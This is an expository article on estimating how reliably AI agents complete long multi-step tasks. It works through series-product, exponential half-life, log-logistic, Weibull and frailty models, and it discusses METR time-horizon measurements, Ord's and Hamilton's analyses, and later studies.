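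*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposes HIP-LLM, a statistical method that incorporates the operational profile. The paper defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, under a given profile. This is closer to what a user of a long procedure needs to know than average accuracy, which describes only the questions already in the test.

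HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as Python and C++ coding. It treats domains as independent but lets results in one subdomain inform estimates for others in the same domain. For example, if there are 1,000 test results for Python and only 20 for C++, the Python results help with the C++ estimate. The profile supplies the weights for combining subdomain estimates into domain estimates, and domain estimates into an overall figure.

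Borrowing data this way helps when some kinds of step are rare, but it could give misleading estimates if the rare steps are also unusually hard. For example, a few database changes that delete old records may have little in common with hundreds that only add new ones, even if both are in the same subdomain.

The method also assumes that tasks are independent draws from the profile, each in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agent workflows break this assumption, because memory and tool use link one outcome to the next, and that such workflows need a fundamentally different model. HIP-LLM could estimate error rates for isolated steps, or for whole jobs that each start afresh, but it can't derive a job's error rate from the error rates of its steps.

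### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent makes no errors in 300 independent trials of a step. Its step error probability could be zero, but it could also be higher. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.99%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

If the error probability is 0.99% per step, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake. If it is zero, the chance is 100%. A perfect score on 300 trials is compatible with both error probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether the agent will usually complete the procedure without a mistake.

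A Bayesian calculation gives a single figure instead of a range, but the figure depends on the prior, which describes what the forecaster believed before the test. If the forecaster considered every error probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of 100 more steps without an error is 301/401, or 75%. With the same data, the Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 87%, and a more pessimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen 2 errors in 20 trials, gives 58%. HIP-LLM uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers they produce, so a reader can see how much of the forecast comes from assumptions.

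More trials narrow the range. After N trials without an error, the 95% lower bound on the all-correct probability for n independent steps is 0.05^(n/N). For a procedure of 100 steps, this gives:

| Lower bound on all-correct probability | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 37% | 300 |
| 50% | about 430 |
| 90% | about 2,840 |
| 99% | about 29,800 |

A single error raises the requirement for the 90% bound to about 4,500 trials.

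Repeating the same few problems doesn't meet these requirements. Suppose the 300 trials were 10 different problems, each run 30 times. If the agent always gets a given problem right or always gets it wrong, the repetitions add no information, and the forecaster effectively has 10 trials. The upper bound on the error probability for a new problem is then 26%, not 1%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a report from the AI company Anthropic in which Miller uses clustered standard errors to allow for related test items. This helps when the agent has made some errors. If it has made none, the standard error is zero however the items are grouped, so the number of distinct problems is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

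Testing steps in isolation takes about as many steps as testing the whole procedure. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster could also reach the 90% bound with 29 error-free runs of the whole 100-step procedure, or 2,900 steps. Isolated tests are still worthwhile if each one takes much less work to set up and check, or if the results will serve for many different procedures. But full runs also test how the agent handles long contexts, leftover files and its own choice of steps.

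## Multiplying the steps: the independent baseline

Once every step has an error probability, the simplest way to forecast success is to treat the procedure as a series system with independent parts and multiply the probabilities of getting each step right. A forecaster can then correct this baseline where its assumptions are wrong.

### The series product

If an agent gets step 1 right with probability p₁, step 2 with probability p₂, and so on, and the errors are independent, the all-correct probability for n steps is:

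p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If n steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without an error about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the probability of getting every step right is 50.5% for 68 steps and just under 50% for 69.

When steps have different error probabilities, the forecaster multiplies their individual success probabilities. Suppose a job has 40 file edits, each with an error probability of 0.2%, and five database changes, each with an error probability of 4%. The probability of getting every step right is 0.998^40 × 0.96^5, or about 75%. Halving the error probability of the 40 edits raises this to 78%, but halving that of the five database changes raises it to 83%.

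The sum of the error probabilities is the expected number of errors, here 40 × 0.002 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.28. When the individual probabilities are small, the probability of getting every step right is roughly e^(−expected errors), here e^(−0.28), or 76%. A job with one expected error has about a 37% chance of being completed without errors, whether it has 20 steps or 2,000.

To find how long a procedure an agent can complete with a required probability s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms:

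n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Rounding down to whole steps gives the longest procedure that meets each requirement:

| Step error probability | 50% all-correct | 90% all-correct | 99% all-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 steps | 2 steps | none |
| 1% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 21 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.1% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |

Halving the error probability roughly doubles the reachable length, because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, so n is close to −ln(s)/e. An agent that improves from 99% to 99.5% per step can therefore do jobs about twice as long at the same overall success probability, even though the gain looks minor on a benchmark. For a job of fixed length, halving the error probability changes the all-correct probability to roughly its square root. Over 100 steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.5% raises the all-correct probability from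 37% to 61%.

### From steps to time

The same calculation works with time in place of steps. Suppose an agent has the same small chance λ of a fatal error in every human-minute of a task. Cut a task of t minutes into m equal pieces. Each piece succeeds with probability of about 1 − λt/m, and the whole task with probability (1 − λt/m)^m. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

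If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay. The half-life, T₅₀ = ln(2)/λ, is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has a hazard rate of about 1.2% per minute and succeeds on 71% of half-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

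The horizon for any other success rate s follows from the length formula:

T_s = T₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success this gives 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and for 99% it gives 1/69. (The 69 is the same number as in the example with 99% per step, because both come from dividing ln(0.5) by ln(0.99).)

### METR's tasks and its curve

The main evidence on whether agents follow such a curve comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and measured it on 170 tasks from three collections:

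- 66 software actions with a single step, which take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names.
- 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST, which take between a minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation.
- 7 research problems in machine learning from a collection called RE-Bench, all rated at eight hours.

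METR asked skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it used a threshold based on human performance.

Kwa and colleagues then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results. If h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length, the chance of success on a task of length t is:

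1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. With β = 1, doubling the length of the task halves the odds. The best agent in the study, which used OpenAI's o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The hazard rate on this curve varies with length. With β = 1, it is 1/(h + t) at length t, so an agent with a one-hour horizon starts with a 1.7% chance of failing per minute, which falls to 0.8% after an hour and 0.3% after four hours.

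### Ord's half-life analysis

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) drew an exponential curve over METR's chart for each of six agents. The exponential fitted better than METR's curve for some agents and worse for others, and he judged it about as good overall. He preferred it because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable parameter, while METR's has two.

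Ord also checked the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. METR had estimated these at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25. The exponential model predicts 0.32, and he thought the difference was within the margin of error.

Ord inferred from the fit that long tasks probably consist of many subtasks in sequence, and that failing any one of them fails the task. On this account, the predicted chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether an analyst treats it as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. Ord also took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The account also explains why an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work on Monday has only a 25% chance of succeeding on both Monday and Tuesday.

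The ratios also determine how long users would wait for higher reliability. Ord calculated that with a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, the 99% horizon about four years after, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. With a four-month doubling time, these delays shrink to about seven months, two years and three years.

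METR found almost the same doubling time for 50% and 80% horizons, 212 and 213 days in the figures Ord used. A hazard rate that is constant within a task and halves every seven months would produce this. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) also claims that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point lengthens all horizons by the same factor, whatever the shape of the curve. That is only true in general if the hazard rate is constant. Suppose it is 1% per minute for the first 30 minutes and 0.1% afterwards. Halving it throughout makes the 50% horizon 2.6 times as long and the 80% horizon nearly 8 times as long. So equal doubling times don't show that agents improved because their hazard rate fell by the same factor at every point.

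People in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, so a constant rate would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the human data combine people of different ability, and that an average of several exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one. Combining tasks with different hazard rates could make an agent's curve fall more slowly in the same way.

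Ord called his results "merely suggestive", said that the hazard rate was only roughly constant, and asked for a formal statistical comparison of the two curves, which he had not made. He also noted that METR's tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and put few limits on resources, so other kinds of task might give a different pattern.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The squaring rule predicts 21% for the longer tasks, so it doesn't match these figures well. The two groups may contain different kinds of work, though, so this is a weak test.

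### How far the two curves differ

The exponential and METR's curve are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon but differ much more at the high success rates that most users need. The table shows both curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. METR's curve uses β = 1, which puts its 80% horizon at a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Required success | Exponential: fraction of 50% horizon | Exponential: task length | METR's curve: fraction of 50% horizon | METR's curve: task length |
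|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 2 h 35 min | 1/4 | 2 h |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 73 min | 1/9 | 53 min |
| 99% | 1/69 | 7 min | 1/99 | 5 min |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 42 s | 1/999 | 29 s |

The last column uses the formula from METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions, which gives the horizon for success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). The column's values are sensitive to β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of six, the 99% horizon in this example would be little more than a minute.

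The exponential curve is more pessimistic than METR's for tasks much longer than the horizon. It gives the same agent a 6% chance of completing a 32-hour task, while METR's gives 20%. For an 80-hour task, the chances are 0.1% and 9%.

METR's data don't show which curve is right at high success rates. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they couldn't confidently measure a 95% horizon. METR's running tracker of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result. A forecaster who quotes a 99% horizon for an agent is therefore extrapolating from one of these curves.

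### METR's measurements in 2026

METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks these down into 157 from HCAST, five from RE-Bench and the 66 short actions. METR now runs each agent six times per task. In March it corrected its curve fitting, which had mistakenly included a penalty term.

Locating a 50% horizon requires enough tasks that the agent fails, and by early 2026 the best agents failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

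On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the January suite. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This claim is second-hand, and a forecaster should check the success rate and confidence interval before using it.

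The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, although the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The times also depend on who does the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. Suppose a maintainer needs 20 minutes for a job and the agent has a two-hour half-life. The forecast success rate is 89% using the maintainer's time, but 56% using the time of a contractor who takes 5 times as long (100 minutes) and 12.5% using that of one who takes 18 times as long (six hours).

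Tasks that take humans longer aren't always harder for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for an AI varies with human time. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks should succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks, so the exponential must describe that range poorly.

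The forecast also depends on what counts as one task. METR doesn't treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. It reserves long task lengths for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. But if a user needs all thousand answers to be right, the batch is a series system, and the forecaster should multiply the chances of success on the individual problems instead of looking up a thousand hours on METR's curve.

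Horizons may be shorter on ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete.

### The assumptions and which way they err

Forecasting task success as pⁿ requires several assumptions. The table shows how the forecast is affected when each one is wrong but the average step error probability is right.

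| Assumption | How it can be wrong | The forecast is then |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is necessary | Some steps are optional or have a backup | too low |
| Errors are independent | Errors tend to fall in the same runs | too low |
| All tasks have the same error probability per step | Some tasks are easy throughout and others hard | too low, especially for long tasks |
| All steps in a task are equally difficult | Errors are concentrated in a few hard steps | too high |
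| Nobody repairs errors | The agent or a checker catches some of them | too low |

The second row shows the usual effect of dependence on a series system. If ten steps each fail 5% of the time and always fail together, 95% of runs have no errors, compared with 60% if the steps are independent.

Hard steps within a single task have the opposite effect. If nine steps never fail and the tenth fails half the time, the average error probability is again 5%, but the task succeeds only 50% of the time. The forecaster can avoid this mistake by multiplying the steps' individual success probabilities instead of using the average.

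Most of these failures make the forecast too low, but the product is still not a safe lower limit. The forecast will be too high if the step error probability came from easier conditions than the real run, or if the list of steps leaves out something the agent has to get right.

### What a good fit can't establish

Even a very good exponential fit wouldn't show that agents fail by getting one of many subtasks wrong. Suppose an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, and the share it can solve halves with each additional hour of task length. Its success rate would follow an exponential exactly, but chance would play no part in any run, and retrying a failed task would never help.

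METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 are partly like this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. The smooth curve therefore mainly describes how many tasks of each length the agent can do, and may be a very poor predictor of the next run of a particular task.

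The exponential fit also doesn't show that agents rarely recover from mistakes. Suppose one agent makes errors on 5% of steps and repairs four out of five, while another makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none. Both have a 1% chance per step of making an error that lasts. If those rates are constant, both agents' success rates fall exponentially with task length, with the same half-life.

Failed runs give some direct evidence about causes. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and classified half as abandoning the task prematurely. In 31 failures by the older GPT-4, the most common problem was repeating actions that had already failed. An agent equally likely to give up in any minute would still have a constant hazard rate, but the remedy would be to make it more persistent. Better accuracy on individual subtasks might not help much.

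A better test of the step mechanism is to divide some long tasks into subtasks before running them, measure how often the agent completes each subtask when the work up to that point is correct, and compare the product of those rates with its success rate on the whole tasks. If the product is 40% and the agent completes 70% of the whole tasks, it is probably repairing errors or finding ways around them. If it completes 20%, the subtask tests were easier than the real work or the decomposition missed something.

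## Allowing for tasks and steps of unequal difficulty

An average step error probability usually combines results from easy and hard tasks. A forecaster who puts that average into the series product will underestimate how often the agent completes long tasks, and the gap soon becomes large.

### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Suppose an agent errs on 0.2% of steps in half of its tasks and on 2% of steps in the other half, so its pooled average is 1.1%. If errors within each task are independent, the all-correct probabilities are:

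| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks together | Forecast from the pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 82% | 13% | 48% | 33% |
| 300 | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 14% | about 0 | 7% | 0.002% |

At ten steps the last two columns differ by less than half a percentage point, so success rates on short tests barely reveal the problem. By 300 steps nearly all runs on hard tasks have failed, and the overall success rate depends almost entirely on the easy tasks.

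Pooling lowers the forecast because of Jensen's inequality, under which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For a task of n steps, where n is at least two, the probability of getting every step right, (1 − e)ⁿ, is a convex function of the step error probability e. In the example, the true success rate is halfway along the line between the easy and hard tasks, and the pooled forecast is on the curve below it. The same holds for any mixture, so pooling can only make this kind of forecast too low.

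The 48% applies to a task picked at random. If the user can tell which kind of task it is, the right forecast is 82% or 13%.

### Uneven steps inside one procedure

If a single procedure always has 50 easy steps and 50 hard ones, with the same two error probabilities, the probability of getting every step right is 0.998^50 × 0.98^50, or 32.9%. Applying the average error probability to all 100 steps gives 33.1%. Differences in difficulty between the steps of a fixed procedure therefore only slightly lower the probability of success.

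This is because the logarithm of the product is the sum of ln(1 − e) over the steps, and ln(1 − e) is concave, so Jensen's inequality works in the opposite direction. When the error probabilities are small, the product is lower than the pooled forecast by a fraction of about n/2 times their variance, which is 0.4% here. The difference is large only when a few steps are very likely to fail.

If the difficulty of each step were random and independent of the others, the average success rate would equal the pooled forecast exactly. The curve bends upwards only when hard steps tend to occur in the same tasks. For example, a job in a rare programming language may be hard throughout, while an ordinary job may have just one hard step, such as an awkward database change.

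A forecaster should record which task each error came from. Suppose an agent makes a total of 30 errors across 30 tasks of 100 steps each. If every step had the same independent 1% error probability, about 11 of the 30 tasks would have no errors. If all the errors came from five tasks, the other 25 would have none.

### The frailty formula

Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people or machines last, accounts for this by giving each case a frailty, a hidden number that multiplies its hazard rate. A task with a frailty of 2 has twice the average hazard rate at every point.

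*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to the time AI agents take to finish tasks. Each task has a random frailty with a mean of 1, and the baseline survival curve is raised to the power of that frailty. All the agents that attempt a task share its frailty, so their results are correlated even if they work separately.

For a forecast of success, let λ be the average hazard rate and Z a task's frailty. A task of length t then succeeds with probability e^(−Zλt). If Z follows a gamma distribution (a common choice for positive quantities) with mean 1 and variance v, averaging over all tasks gives:

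S(t) = (1 + vλt)^(−1/v)

As v approaches zero, this becomes the exponential curve. For any v above zero, the hazard rate of the combined curve is λ/(1 + vλt), which falls as length increases even though each task has a constant hazard rate.

With v = 1 the formula becomes 1/(1 + λt), which is METR's curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/λ. Each task could therefore have Ord's constant hazard rate, with its own half-life, while the average over tasks follows METR's curve.

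The formula can be inaccurate for long tasks. The error rates in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above have a variance of about 0.67 when scaled to a mean of 1. A gamma mixture with that variance and the same average error rate gives success rates of 44% at 100 steps and 18% at 300, while the true rates are 48% and 28%. Success on long tasks depends on the share of tasks that are very easy, which the mean and variance don't determine.

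### Hamilton's Weibull curves

Another way to let the hazard rate change with length is the Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of parts. It has a scale s and a shape parameter k:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it falls with length if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Doubling a task's length changes its success probability from p to p^(2^k). An agent with a 50% chance of success on one-hour tasks would have a 25% chance on two-hour tasks if k = 1, but 35% if k = 0.6.

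Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results. He estimated k at about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models, and found it was below 1 for every model. Newer models had lower hazard rates overall, but k was not clearly related to a model's size or accuracy. He warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

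Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves using the Bayesian Information Criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The Weibull did better for seven language models and the logistic for another seven. The logistic did slightly better in a combined analysis. METR later tested several curves by predicting results on each family of related tasks from results on the others. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well, and the best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

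Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded mainly because k was significantly below 1 for every model. He described the values of k as clustering around 0.6, which is at the bottom of Hamilton's range for the leading models.

The following table adds a Weibull curve to the earlier comparison for an agent with an eight-hour 50% horizon.

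| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 32-hour tasks | Success on 80-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 h 35 min | 7 min | 6% | 0.1% |
| METR's, with β = 1 | 2 h | 5 min | 20% | 9% |
| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 1 h 13 min | 25 s | 20% | 6% |

When the 50% horizon is fixed, a lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. Ord reported that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's (the log-logistic is the curve METR uses). He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

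The factor of twenty depends on the particular fits. If a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve agree at 20% and 80% success, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about four, and their 99.9% horizons by about twelve. Hamilton gives both tenfold and a hundredfold for the gap at 99.9%, so he evidently mislabeled one of them. He estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally fairly independent.

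### What the 50% and 80% horizons show

If a Weibull curve passes through an agent's 50% and 80% horizons, its shape parameter is:

k = 1.133 / ln(T₅₀/T₈₀)

The 1.133 is the logarithm of ln(0.5)/ln(0.8). A ratio above the exponential curve's 3.1 gives a k below 1.

| Agent and data | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 0.83 |
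| Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected curve fitting | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, also adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 | 0.63 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 | at most 0.69 |

None of these pairs matches the exponential ratio, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close. But they can't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve fits better, because METR reads both horizons from one fitted logistic curve. Each pair reflects only that curve's slope, and the implied k is 0.82 times METR's β. Choosing between the curves requires success rates measured directly at other task lengths.

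Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to be close to the human value. Those two horizons imply an unusually low k, but Hamilton's fit to the individual results gave it a k similar to other models', which puzzled Ord.

METR's tests of its own curve suggest a possible explanation: the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there can make the whole fitted curve much flatter. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Those figures imply a k of at least about 0.75, compared with 0.49 from the real data. A Weibull curve allows more failures on short tasks, so a few such failures should flatten the curve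 less.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The adjusted row in the table estimates the result without this noise. The adjustment raises the implied k for Opus 4.6 from 0.49 to 0.63, though METR warns that it is very uncertain. A low k may therefore partly reflect errors in the estimated task lengths.

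### Why a run may not grow safer

Hamilton took k below 1 as a sign that agents get better as a task goes on. He described a falling hazard rate as "if you haven't failed yet, you probably won't". METR's curve can't establish that agents improve during a task, because it compares whole runs on tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow a run from beginning to end.

In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the average hazard rate is 1.1% at the first step. After 100 steps, 86% of the error-free runs are on easy tasks, so the average hazard rate among all error-free runs is down to 0.45%. After 300 steps, it's 0.21%. Although no run has become safer, the average falls because most runs on hard tasks have already had an error and are no longer counted.

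A supervisor who doesn't know which kind of task an agent is working on can reasonably become more confident as the run continues without an error. But if the supervisor knows that the task is hard, the chance of an error at the next step is still 2%.

The low value of k for humans has the same problem, because METR's human data combine people of different ability as well as tasks of different difficulty. Hamilton cautioned that the time humans take on a task and its difficulty are almost the same thing in these data.

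Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out that if each task has a Weibull hazard and a random frailty unrelated to its length, a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task k of β or more. Similarly, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 across tasks means only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

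Repeated runs of the same task can narrow this down. If a task has a constant hazard rate, the chance of succeeding twice in a row is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), which is also the chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. Averaging over tasks preserves this equality as long as frailty is unrelated to length. So if hazard rates are constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. The hazard rate rises within tasks if both runs succeed more often than that, and falls if they do so less often.

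For example, on a curve with β = 0.8, two runs of the same task at an agent's 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if k within tasks is 0.8, 36% if k is 1, and 43% if k is 2.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public sets of runs, covering 33 models in the original release and 20 in the newer one. None of the main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard rate within tasks. For all five leading models in the original release, pairs of runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard rate, with 95% intervals that excluded a constant one. The same was true of three of the five leading models with enough data in the newer release. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed this result.

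Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of runs in groups of four. The 50% horizon for a single run was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon for succeeding in all four runs. Constant hazard rates within tasks would make it four times as long.

These results depend on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, and the mix of difficulty must be the same at every length. Reading k as a change within a run also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. If longer tasks are harder from the beginning, the test could indicate a rising hazard rate even though no run becomes riskier as it goes on. (Zhao's preprint also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, though Zhao checked the proofs and results.)

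### The *Beyond pass@1* experiment

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reported in *Beyond pass@1* that success falls faster than exponentially as tasks get longer. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 33 tasks for each combination of subject and length. Each model tried every task three times with each of two agent designs, for 23,392 completed runs.

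With the simpler design, the average success rates were:

| Estimated human time | Average success |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues compared these results with a geometric forecast that treats tasks of 5 to 30 minutes as twice as long as the shortest ones, and tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long. The model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks, so its forecast success rate on the 30-to-120-minute tasks was 0.758^4, or 33%. Its actual rate was 22%. Mistral Nemo's forecast rate on the 5-to-30-minute tasks was 29%, and its actual rate was 12%.

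The full results don't support a general rule that success declines faster than exponentially. Six of the ten models did worse than their geometric forecasts on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, but eight did better on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. On those longer tasks, DeepSeek V3 succeeded 85% of the time, compared with a forecast of 74%, and Mistral Small succeeded 63% of the time, compared with a forecast of 30%. Average success rose slightly on the longest tasks, where a faster-than-exponential decline should have been most obvious.

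The choice of unit explains much of the disagreement with METR's curve. Multipliers of two and four are roughly right for tool calls in the study's software tasks, but human time increases much more. If a typical short task takes four minutes and a typical task in the 30-to-120-minute group takes an hour, DeepSeek V3 would succeed on 0.929^15, or 33%, of the longer tasks at a constant hazard rate per human-minute. It actually succeeds on 85%, so its success rate declines much more slowly than exponentially in human time.

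How quickly scores fall as tasks get longer also depends on the kind of work. Average scores with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. Document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes might need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that took people as long needed 15 to 25.

Some of the decline could still be faster than exponential. Khanal and colleagues stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, and these limits mostly affect long tasks. Longer tasks may also be harder from the start. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. That looks more like a difference in difficulty than small errors adding up.

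Positive correlation between errors makes a series system more reliable if each step's error probability is fixed, so it can't explain the fast decline that Khanal and colleagues attributed to it. For two steps, the chance that both succeed is the product of their individual success probabilities plus the covariance between the failures. The formula in their paper's appendix subtracts a term for correlation where it should add one. An error probability that rises during the run could produce a faster decline.

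### Splitting a plan between fresh agents

According to one forum argument, if k is below 1, splitting a long plan between fresh agents must be worse than giving it to a single agent, because each new agent starts again at a high hazard rate. In its example, the plan takes 160 hours and the agents have a 40-hour horizon and k = 0.7. One agent would complete the plan 16% of the time. If ten agents each did 16 hours of it, each would succeed 69% of the time, so all ten would succeed only about 3% of the time.

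If k is low because tasks differ in difficulty, this multiplication is wrong. The 69% is an average over many 16-hour tasks, but the ten pieces all come from the same plan. If one piece is easy, the others probably are too.

Suppose a 300-step job from the mixture of easy and hard tasks is split into three 100-step pieces, each given to a fresh agent. The average success rate for 100 steps is 48%. Cubing it gives 11%, which is too low because the pieces share the job's difficulty. If the first piece succeeds, the job is probably easy, so the second succeeds 72% of the time. If both succeed, the third succeeds 80% of the time. The correct success rate for the whole job is 0.48 × 0.72 × 0.80, or 28%, the same as for one agent doing all 300 steps.

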